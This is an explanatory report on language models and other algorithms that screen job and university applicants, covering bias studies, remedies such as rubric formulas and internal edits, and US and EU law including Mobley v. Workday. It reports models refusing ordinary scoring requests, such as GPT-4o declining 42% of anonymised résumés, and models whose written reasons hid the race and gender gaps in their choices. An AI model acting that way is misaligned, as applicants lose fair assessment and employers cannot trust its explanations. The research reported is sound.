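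Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of employers sharing an algorithm. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one either way. Rejection by one employer doesn't imply rejection by the next, even if both rank applicants identically, because once the first has hired its top choice, the runner-up ranks first among those left. Employers with different algorithms can also all reject the same person. If each algorithm ranks a different applicant first, someone they all rank second may get no job.

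This is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms cause unemployment. In the ten-employer example, independent errors let more people through partly because the number of places is unlimited. But the reply doesn't show that the right people get the jobs. With a shared error, employers keep ranking the same qualified applicant below weaker ones, and that applicant may have to wait until many of them have been hired.

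Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more convincing, that several different algorithms together contain more information about applicants than one algorithm of the same quality. A single tool that combined them could recover this information, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. Combining language models effectively is harder because they share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98% of legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Applicants may also begin to write for the screening tool instead of a human reader, which helps them more if every employer uses the same tool.

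The best evidence from real applicants concerns older software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Among people who applied for four positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 10% from all four. If the decisions were independent, the figure would be about 3%, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, compared with roughly 1 in 6,000 if the decisions were independent.

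Some of these people may have been unsuited to the jobs, since the researchers had no independent measure of ability. The researchers found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' experiment with 83,000 invented applications, and suggest that centralized screening may explain the difference. But Kline and colleagues made their résumés about equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree on.

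The same study supports the argument that employers with different requirements decide differently. Pymetrics trained each algorithm on a client's own employees. When the researchers had 495 of these algorithms assess 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. Most people apply to far fewer employers, though, and usually for similar jobs. In a simulation where applicants chose among jobs related to the ones they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if the decisions had been independent.

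Language models may treat an applicant more or less uniformly across jobs than these algorithms do. A general-purpose model receives a new job description from each employer, so it can rank the same people differently for different jobs. But if it misreads a foreign degree or a gap in employment, it may repeat that mistake for every job the person applies for.

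## Setting weights, repeat runs and human review

An organization whose tool fails one of these tests can often repair it, though each remedy leaves some errors in place. If the implicit weights are wrong, people can set them themselves. If the results depend on chance or order, the organization can shuffle and repeat the requests. It can also try to reduce differences between groups and add human reviewers.

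### Let the model find the evidence and people set the weights

The most direct cure for wrong weights is to stop asking the model for an overall judgment. Instead, the model fills in a rubric and quotes the line that supports each entry. A formula chosen by the employer then turns the entries into a score:

score = Σ w(k)·x(k)

Here x(k) is the entry for qualification k, such as 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and w(k) is the number of points the employer gives it. For the backend engineer, an employer might give 30 points for SQL, 20 for web interfaces, 20 for automated testing and 10 for each year of experience up to three. An applicant with everything gets 100, and one who lacks only testing gets 80. These scores are the same for any model that reads the résumés correctly.

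The formula can't correct a wrong entry, so if the model marks testing as present when it isn't, the applicant gets 20 points too many. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, MiniMax-M3's rubrics caught only 26% of the missing requirements, so an employer should test the entries before relying on the sum.

Evidence that formulas combine information better than people do predates language models. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. Each study compared how well a formula and experts predicted the same outcome. The experts had all the information the formula used, and in many cases more. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome.

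| Outcome | Samples | Expert judgment | Formula | Formula, weights reused on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Weights fitted to one group of people partly fit that group's quirks, so they predict less well for the next group. The last column allows for this loss, while the column before it assumes that the organization keeps improving the weights with new data. In the last column, the formula loses its advantage over experts for advancement and other academic results, but experts never predict better than the formula.

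The difference for job performance is large enough to matter. Suppose half of all applicants would do a job well, the employer hires the 30% with the highest predicted performance, and both predicted and actual performance follow bell curves. About 63% of the people hired do well if the correlation between the two is 0.28, compared with about 71% if it is 0.44.

Experts lose accuracy largely because they are inconsistent. They may give work history a lot of weight for one applicant and little for the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments and applied the same way to everyone predicted outcomes better than the expert did.

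These studies compared formulas with people, so the result may only partly apply to language models. A simple sum accounted for 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores for freelancers, which suggests that a formula would have less inconsistency to remove from Gemini's scores than from people's. The gain would then come mainly from correcting the weights, for example by dropping Gemini's penalty for asking for a low daily rate.

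### When a formula misses the unusual case

A formula has no entry for exceptional circumstances, such as a parent's death in the year a student's grades dropped. The experts in Kuncel and colleagues' studies were free to make exceptions for such cases, but they still predicted less well overall than the formulas did. In the research they cite, experts' insights beyond the formula typically add little or nothing. Some exceptions are surely justified, but people seem to make too many unjustified ones. A college might still accept slightly worse predictions in order to treat the bereaved student fairly, since a correlation with later grades doesn't measure fairness.

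Another objection is that jobs change and the formula becomes outdated. Kuncel and colleagues reply that nobody has documented this, and that the formula keeps most of its predictive power when the right weights shift somewhat. They add that an expert who knows what has changed can update the weights. Their evidence that jobs stay stable comes from studies of managers between 1951 and 1993, so it may be a poor guide to software jobs today.

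They suggest several compromises. An employer can use the formula to reduce a large pool and have people choose among the finalists. Or experts can adjust the formula's score within set limits and record their reasons, so the employer can later check whether the adjustments helped. A small employer without performance data can take weights from published research or average the weights that several experts propose.

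Publishing the formula lets applicants see what counts and challenge mistakes, but they can also use it to decide what to claim. Publication may also change who applies. Kuncel and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who knew their chances of admission generally avoided law schools for which they were under- or overqualified.

### Shuffle, repeat and allow ties

Even with fixed weights, the model's entries vary between runs, and some organizations will keep using overall scores or rankings. The basic remedy is to run each assessment several times with the applicants in different orders and average the results. Changing the order makes any position effect fall on different applicants each time, so averaging reduces both that effect and random errors. Rotating the list takes fewer runs than shuffling it at random. With four applicants, four runs can put each applicant in each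 place once, which cancels any fixed advantage of a place.

Repeat runs are cheap. At the price Purdue paid to score about 1,200 statements once, scoring them all 16 times would cost about $400. An employer can save money by repeating only the assessments near the cutoff, but it has to include applicants just above it as well as just below. If it reassesses only applicants who narrowly failed and accepts anyone who passes the second time, it lowers the standard for some applicants by chance.

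Averaged scores can still be too close to separate two people. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the employer averages n runs for each applicant, two equal applicants will differ by more than

1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

only 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, this margin is 5.5 points for one run, 2.8 for four and 1.4 for 16. The employer can treat smaller differences as ties.

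Two applicants can each tie with a third without tying with each other. With a margin of 2.8, an applicant with 80 points ties with one who has 78, who ties with one who has 76, but the first and third are not tied. A practical solution is to draw a band around the cutoff. Suppose an employer has ten interviews to give, seven applicants score above the band and 12 fall inside it. The seven get interviews, and the employer fills the remaining three places from the 12, either by lottery, which gives each a one-in-four chance, or by human review.

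| Step | Cost | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling and averaging | Several times as many requests | Anything the model gets wrong in every run |
| A band of ties | No immediate decision for some applicants | Wrong scores outside the band |
| Lottery within the band | Ignores any real differences there | Unfairness in who reached the band |
| Human decision within the band | Staff time | Reviewers' inconsistency and prejudices |

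A lottery also helps when many employers use the same model. Without one, an applicant whom the model always places in the band would lose every time to the same slightly higher scorers. With an independent one-in-four chance at each of ten employers, the applicant has a 94% chance of at least one interview.

Shuffling also doesn't remove the influence of other candidates in the same request. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found that models' hiring choices show the attraction effect, a human bias in which an extra option that should make no difference draws people toward one of the original two. Reordering the list leaves the extra candidate in it, so the employer has to vary the comparison group or score each applicant separately.

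### Telling the model to ignore gender

When a tool favors one group, the easiest thing to try is telling it to ignore race and gender. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this in Japanese. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 real American résumés from finance and healthcare to the standard Japanese format, then made 24 copies of each, 12 with men's first names and 12 with women's, all with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored every copy from 1 to 10 for a high-status and a low-status job. Across three versions of the procedure, this took 43,200 requests.

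Without any remedy, women scored 0.162 points higher than otherwise identical men, with a 95% interval of 0.121 to 0.203. When the researchers told the models to disregard the name completely and not to infer gender from it, the difference was still 0.137 points. In their statistical model, the reduction was 0.023 points, which could be due to chance.

The instruction's effect varied by model. The researchers measured each model's preference for women by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences between matched pairs. With the instruction, GPT-4o's preference fell from 0.38 to 0.29 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.31 to 0.24, but Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.07 to 0.13. The experiment tested only one wording, and another might work better.

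In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that anti-bias instructions can work in a simple test but fail in practice. They changed the names on 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and asked models whether to offer an interview. When the prompt included any one of four anti-bias instructions and little other context, the models treated Black and White applicants almost equally.

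The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

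Asking these three models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this part because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men, and the models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender.

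### Removing names and other clues

Hoffstedde and colleagues also had a program remove the names before the résumés went to the models. The preference for women almost vanished, as it had to, because the men's and women's versions were then identical and their scores could differ only through random variation. The result confirms that the name was the only signal of gender in these résumés. It also shows that two identical requests at temperature 0 got the same score only 83% of the time.

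Replacing the name with a placeholder for a private person led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests, so the researchers had to leave it out of this part of the analysis. Software that treats a missing score as a low one would reject these applicants without assessing them. Employers should count refusals before using the tool and try a plainer label, such as an application number.

Real applications contain many other clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés adapted to Singapore. The résumés had no names but suggested four ethnicities and two genders through languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. The models could usually tell which group a résumé suggested, and they favored the markers of Chinese and White men. The Japanese experiment found a preference for women, so an employer can't assume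 that any remaining bias will favor women or minorities. Asking the models for explanations appeared to make the differences larger.

Deleting hobbies would remove some of these clues, but not those in the writing itself. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found wording associated with gender in German résumés written by every family of language models it examined. An applicant who gives a chatbot their name may therefore get a text that still contains clues to their gender after the employer deletes the name.

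### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the model's use of race and gender from the inside. As a model reads, each layer of its calculation represents each token as a long list of numbers. Some directions in this space correspond to concepts, so that texts about women, for example, tend to lie further along a certain direction than texts about men. The procedure has four steps:

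1. Run the model on texts that signal each group, and average the internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads an application, move every list of numbers v to that midpoint.

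The last step uses the formula

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the position of v along the direction u. If texts with White names average 4 on this direction and texts with Black names average 2, the edit sets every application to 3. The rest of the information in v stays as it was.

The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios, then tested the edit on real résumés with four open models. The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Emory's or that of Morehouse, a historically Black college.

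The edit also lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge, by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points. A simpler version, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the edited models still chose the better-qualified applicant, so an employer would have to run that test itself.

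Only an organization that runs an open model itself can make this edit. The experiment also covered only Black and White applicants and men and women, and the prompts usually had no detailed job description. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent* (2026) gives some further support for editing a model's internal representations. Strengthening or weakening a model's representation of expertise noticeably changed how many people it hired. The paper also found that tests of models' choices often understated the distinctions in their representations. A model that treats groups equally under one prompt may therefore still distinguish between them internally, which is consistent with the gaps that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added a company description.

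For most employers, removing names and irrelevant personal details is the better first step. The next is to run a new correspondence experiment with the full prompt they will use. An anti-bias instruction is easy to add, but it doesn't replace that experiment.

### How far people follow a biased recommendation

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch a tool's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers correct racial bias. They recruited people in the United States through an online research platform and analyzed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them, covering 16 occupations.

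For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. All five were men. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

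Participants first decided without AI. In three further rounds, they saw recommendations that the researchers had invented, which were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers copied the moderate bias toward White candidates from the preferences of three real embedding models. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked both White candidates and only one of the others.

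| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favored White candidates about 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Always favored White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Favored White candidates about 25% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Never favored White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices matched moderately biased recommendations so closely that the remaining differences could be due to chance. Participants resisted completely biased recommendations only slightly.

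These figures are less alarming than they look because the four candidates were equally good. Participants could follow the recommendations without choosing a weaker candidate, and a hurried participant could sensibly use them to break the tie. The results show that reviewers pass on a tool's bias when candidates are similar, but not that they would pick a clearly worse candidate on its advice. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and nobody's job depended on their answers. Still, real recruiters also read quickly, and the finalists for a job are often similar.

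Distrusting the tool only partly protected people from its bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favor White candidates for high-status jobs when the tool never favored White candidates. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them mostly resisted complete bias that matched familiar stereotypes, and their choices changed by an average of 4 points. When complete bias went against those stereotypes, their choices changed by 49 points. They may have noticed only the kind of bias they expected. Participants' experience of hiring and knowledge of AI made no clear difference.

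Wilson and colleagues report that having people take an implicit association test before choosing candidates, instead of afterward, could raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job by 13%. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. The evidence for this effect is weak because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. It also concerns stereotyped choices in general, not how closely people followed the tool.

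Having reviewers record their own choice before they see the tool's might be a stronger safeguard, though Wilson and colleagues did not test this. An organization could also average these independent judgments. Kuncel and colleagues expect averaging several raters' judgments to improve human predictions more than any of their other suggestions, because experts' main weakness seems to be inconsistency.

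### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech (2025) uses a model as one of two essay readers rather than as an adviser. Until 2025, two people scored each of an applicant's four short essays, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points on the 12-point scale. The model has replaced one of the two people, and the allowed difference is now two points. University researchers spent three years developing and testing the system with admissions staff, who still make all admissions decisions. The university says the model was tested for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

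The main benefit is saving time. According to Gecker, a human reader takes about two minutes per essay, and Virginia Tech expected to save at least 8,000 hours. Its 57,622 applications would contain about 230,000 essays, so dropping one human reading of each saves about 7,700 hours, minus the time spent on extra readings after disagreements. The university planned to announce decisions in late January 2026, a month earlier than usual. Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026 that AI would bring thousands of students faster decisions that year.

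To see which errors the two-point rule catches, suppose an essay deserves the score t. The person gives it t + e and the model gives it t + f, where e and f are their errors. The difference between the scores is

(t + e) − (t + f) = e − f.

The deserved score cancels out, so the rule detects only differences between the reader's error and the model's. It flags an essay if a tired reader gives it four points too few and the model scores it correctly. It can also catch a model's error in overrating polished but empty writing. ETS, which develops standardized tests, found that its automated scorer gave AI-written essays higher scores than human raters did. Virginia Tech's scorer is a different program, but the rule would catch such an error if it exceeded two points and the human reader didn't share it.

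If the person and the model both give a plainly written essay three points too few, e − f is zero and the essay doesn't go to a second person. Suppose the person's errors and the model's errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, about 35% of essays go to a second person. If they correlate at 0.5, only 18% do, and if they correlate at 0.9, 0.3% do. The individual scores are equally inaccurate in all three cases, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the scores are right.

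The rule can also treat groups unequally even if the person's score stands whenever it is close to the model's. Suppose the model scores one group's essays a point too low. If a person scores one of these essays 1.5 points too high, the two scores differ by 2.5 and a second person reads it. If the person scores it 2.5 points too low, the scores differ by only 1.5 and the person's score stands. The rule is therefore more likely to correct a score for this group that is too high than one that is too low.

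Two human readers can also share prejudices, but the university has had about 200 readers, whose habits vary, while any bias in a single model would recur across all 230,000 essays. The university could look for shared errors by having a second person read a random sample of the essays on which the first reader and the model agree. The second reader should not see the earlier scores. Reading 2% of all essays this way would take roughly 150 hours, a small part of the time saved.

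### Other university uses

Gecker describes uses at other universities that differ in how easily staff can check the result. Georgia Tech introduced a tool that reads transfer students' transcripts, so staff no longer have to enter each course by hand. Anyone can compare its entries with the transcript. Georgia Tech was also testing a tool to find low-income students who don't realize they qualify for federal grants. A false match does little harm if staff confirm eligibility.

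Summaries are harder to check. Stony Brook University was testing a tool that condenses essays and recommendation letters and highlights circumstances such as an illness or a death in the family. The tool could help staff notice unusual cases that a formula misses. But if the summary leaves out the illness, an admissions officer who reads only the summary won't know it is missing. A college can test for this by adding such a circumstance to sample letters and counting how often the summaries mention it.

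The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used AI to evaluate the grammar and style of applicants' essays. After the student newspaper reported this in January 2025, applicants and parents complained, and the university updated its admissions website to say that AI provides "data points" while trained people evaluate every application. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that such data points can influence the people who see them.

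### Retest after every change

A repair holds only for the set-up in which the organization tested it. Which tests it needs to repeat depends on the change:

- **A new model.** Repeat every test and set the cutoff again. The new model may also refuse requests that the old one answered.
- **A new prompt.** Repeat the tests for group differences, validity and the cutoff, even if the new text seems unrelated to them. Karvonen and Marks produced a gap of 11 percentage points by adding only details about the employer.
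- **A new job.** Write new test résumés and measure the weights again. If a formula sets the weights, people have to review them, and the employer has to check that the model recognizes evidence of the new requirements.
- **A new review process.** Measure how often reviewers overrule the tool, and insert some applications with known errors to see whether they notice.

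## What the law requires of these tools

Most legal tests of hiring tools compare how often different groups of applicants pass. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool shortlists 48 of 80 applicants from one group and 12 of 40 from another, the rates are 60% and 30%, and

impact ratio = 30% / 60% = 0.5.

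Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is generally evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb. A higher ratio can still be evidence if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice, and a lower one may mean little if the numbers are small. In the example, a lottery would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in only about 3 of 1,000 draws, so chance is a poor explanation.

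### Why a lottery can pass

The four-fifths guideline compares the rates at which groups are selected. It doesn't measure whether a tool's choices are repeatable or correct, and a lottery in a large pool nearly always satisfies it. With 800 applicants in one group, 400 in the other and 600 places, the ratio of the two rates would fall below 0.8 about once in 3,000 draws.

In small pools, even a fair lottery often fails the four-fifths test. With groups of 80 and 40 applicants competing for 60 places, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher falls below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. With only ten interviews, this happens 73% of the time, because the ratio reaches 0.8 only when the smaller group gets exactly three of them. An employer with few places should combine the results of many similar vacancies and test whether chance could explain the difference.

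The guideline also allows small gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored White applicants by roughly 92% to 90%, a ratio of 0.98. A correspondence experiment, which changes only the applicant's name, detected that preference easily.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is wrong, either. If a smaller share of one group's applicants have a required medical license, a tool that checks licenses perfectly will pass a smaller share of that group.

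### Federal law on hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In a disparate impact case, the applicant has to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

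The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and at this point validity matters. An employer whose tool produces no disparity never has to show that the tool picks good workers. The validity tests described earlier would help only partly with this defense, because they show whether a tool recognizes the listed qualifications but not whether the job requires them.

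Title VII also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, so an employer can't fix a low impact ratio by adding points for one group. It can instead drop an unnecessary requirement or change the weight of a qualification for everyone.

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this area. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact. The EEOC had already deleted its guidance on hiring algorithms. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue.

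The table compares the main laws by the three properties a screening tool needs.

| Law | Equal treatment of groups | Correct choices | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | No advance test, but liability for unjustified disparities | Part of the employer's defense | No test |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly audit of impact ratios | No test | No test |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Ban on discriminatory effects, but no set test | No test | No test |
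| California employment rules | Ban on discrimination, with testing as evidence | Part of the employer's defense | No test |
| California privacy rules | Condition of an exemption | Condition of an exemption | No test |
| EU AI Act | Checks of data for bias | Declared level of accuracy | Consistent performance |

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had an independent audit within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation.

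The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a penalty for Black men that higher scores for Black women would otherwise hide. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure may help an applicant who sues under Title VII.

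For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this can make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves, and one group averages 0.2 standard deviations higher. About 54% of that group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the ratio of the second share to the first is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of all applicants, it interviews 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

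The city's rules also let several employers share one audit based on their combined records. A shared audit works poorly for language models because adding a description of the employer to the prompt can be enough to create large racial gaps, as Karvonen and Marks found.

Many employers can avoid the law. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, counts more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including those people reach. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it doesn't need an audit.

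In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The responsible city department mostly waited for complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Compliance with the law is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked a tool carefully.

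### State rules

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment or hiring, even if the effect is unintended. Employers must tell applicants that they use AI and may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait. The law does not prescribe an audit, so each employer must decide how to test for discriminatory effects.

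California's employment regulations have covered automated decisions since October 2025. They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how well, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the tool's data for four years. A tester's fixed set of applications and saved results could therefore become evidence for either side.

Starting January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations also require larger businesses to tell people before using a tool that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, and generally to let them opt out. A business that uses the tool only to judge how well applicants would perform can refuse the opt-out if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception gives businesses a direct reason to test validity. The regulations don't apply to public universities or most nonprofit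 ones.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that part of a Connecticut law known as SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. Such a provision doesn't tell employers which tests to run.

Colorado's law has been the least stable. In 2024 the state passed a broad law on high-risk AI that included duties to assess tools for discrimination, then postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Its content and timing were disputed again during the 2026 legislative session. An employer hiring there needs to check the current statute, because many published summaries describe the 2024 text.

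### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended to filter job applications, evaluate candidates or determine admission to education at any level. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone them to December 2, 2027.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider must manage risks, examine the data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and perform consistently, and the provider must state its level of accuracy in the instructions. A provider would find it hard to show accuracy and consistency without validity and repeat tests. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio.

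Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants about it. Public universities and other public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it.

An employer that writes its own prompt for a general-purpose chatbot may have both sets of duties. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A company that has a chatbot rank applicants may therefore have to produce the documentation and test results that it would otherwise get from a vendor.

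The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, possibly including one that copies grades from transcripts. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work, so a tool that scores applicants will rarely qualify.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the restriction may still apply when a recruiter makes the final decision but routinely follows a tool's score.

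### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is now considering a similar question about who makes the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, Columbus, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that some rejections came within hours. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact.

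In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people over 40 could choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" label could be enough to qualify an applicant, but Lin did not decide whether any label below "strong" would be.

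At this stage, the plaintiffs only had to substantially allege that they had been subject to a common policy. The ruling only let them notify others, and Lin did not decide whether the software disadvantages older people.

Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, since its customers choose whether to turn on the AI features and how to use the results. Lin replied that software can participate in a decision without making the final one. But Workday wouldn't be liable as the employers' agent if its software only applied criteria an employer had chosen, like a spreadsheet sorting applicants by age. No ruling in the case applies this distinction to language models. A model that gives an overall score uses weights the employer never set, so it seems less like the spreadsheet than a rubric whose scores are combined using the employer's own formula.

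Several rulings followed in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the company's lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice, which made it confidential.
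- On June 22, Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday's conduct at its California headquarters even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that the company can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are.

The June ruling also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the procedure for adding it. Workday called the claims false and said its technology looks only at qualifications (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

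Under the May ruling, Workday can say publicly that it tests for bias and still keep the results confidential, so employers who buy such software should ask for the results in their contracts or run their own tests.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data didn't include it.

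The company also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to treating any rejection as a sign that the software influenced it. But most applications fail, so similar reports from a few people can't rule out a difference in rejection rates. Measuring that difference would require the ages and results of many applicants to employers with and without the feature.

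Even if recruiters made every final decision, the software could have influenced them. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people largely followed biased recommendations when candidates were equally qualified. The experiment doesn't show whether Workday's customers did the same, which would have to be checked in their hiring records.

The court has scheduled a hearing on both requests for March 9, 2027, and nobody has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate. Some of the disputed features are not language models. Workday says two companies built them and trained them on different data, and the age claim covers applications since September 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The case is still relevant to language models because it may establish when the seller of a scoring tool shares responsibility for its customers' hiring decisions.

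### Race in university admissions

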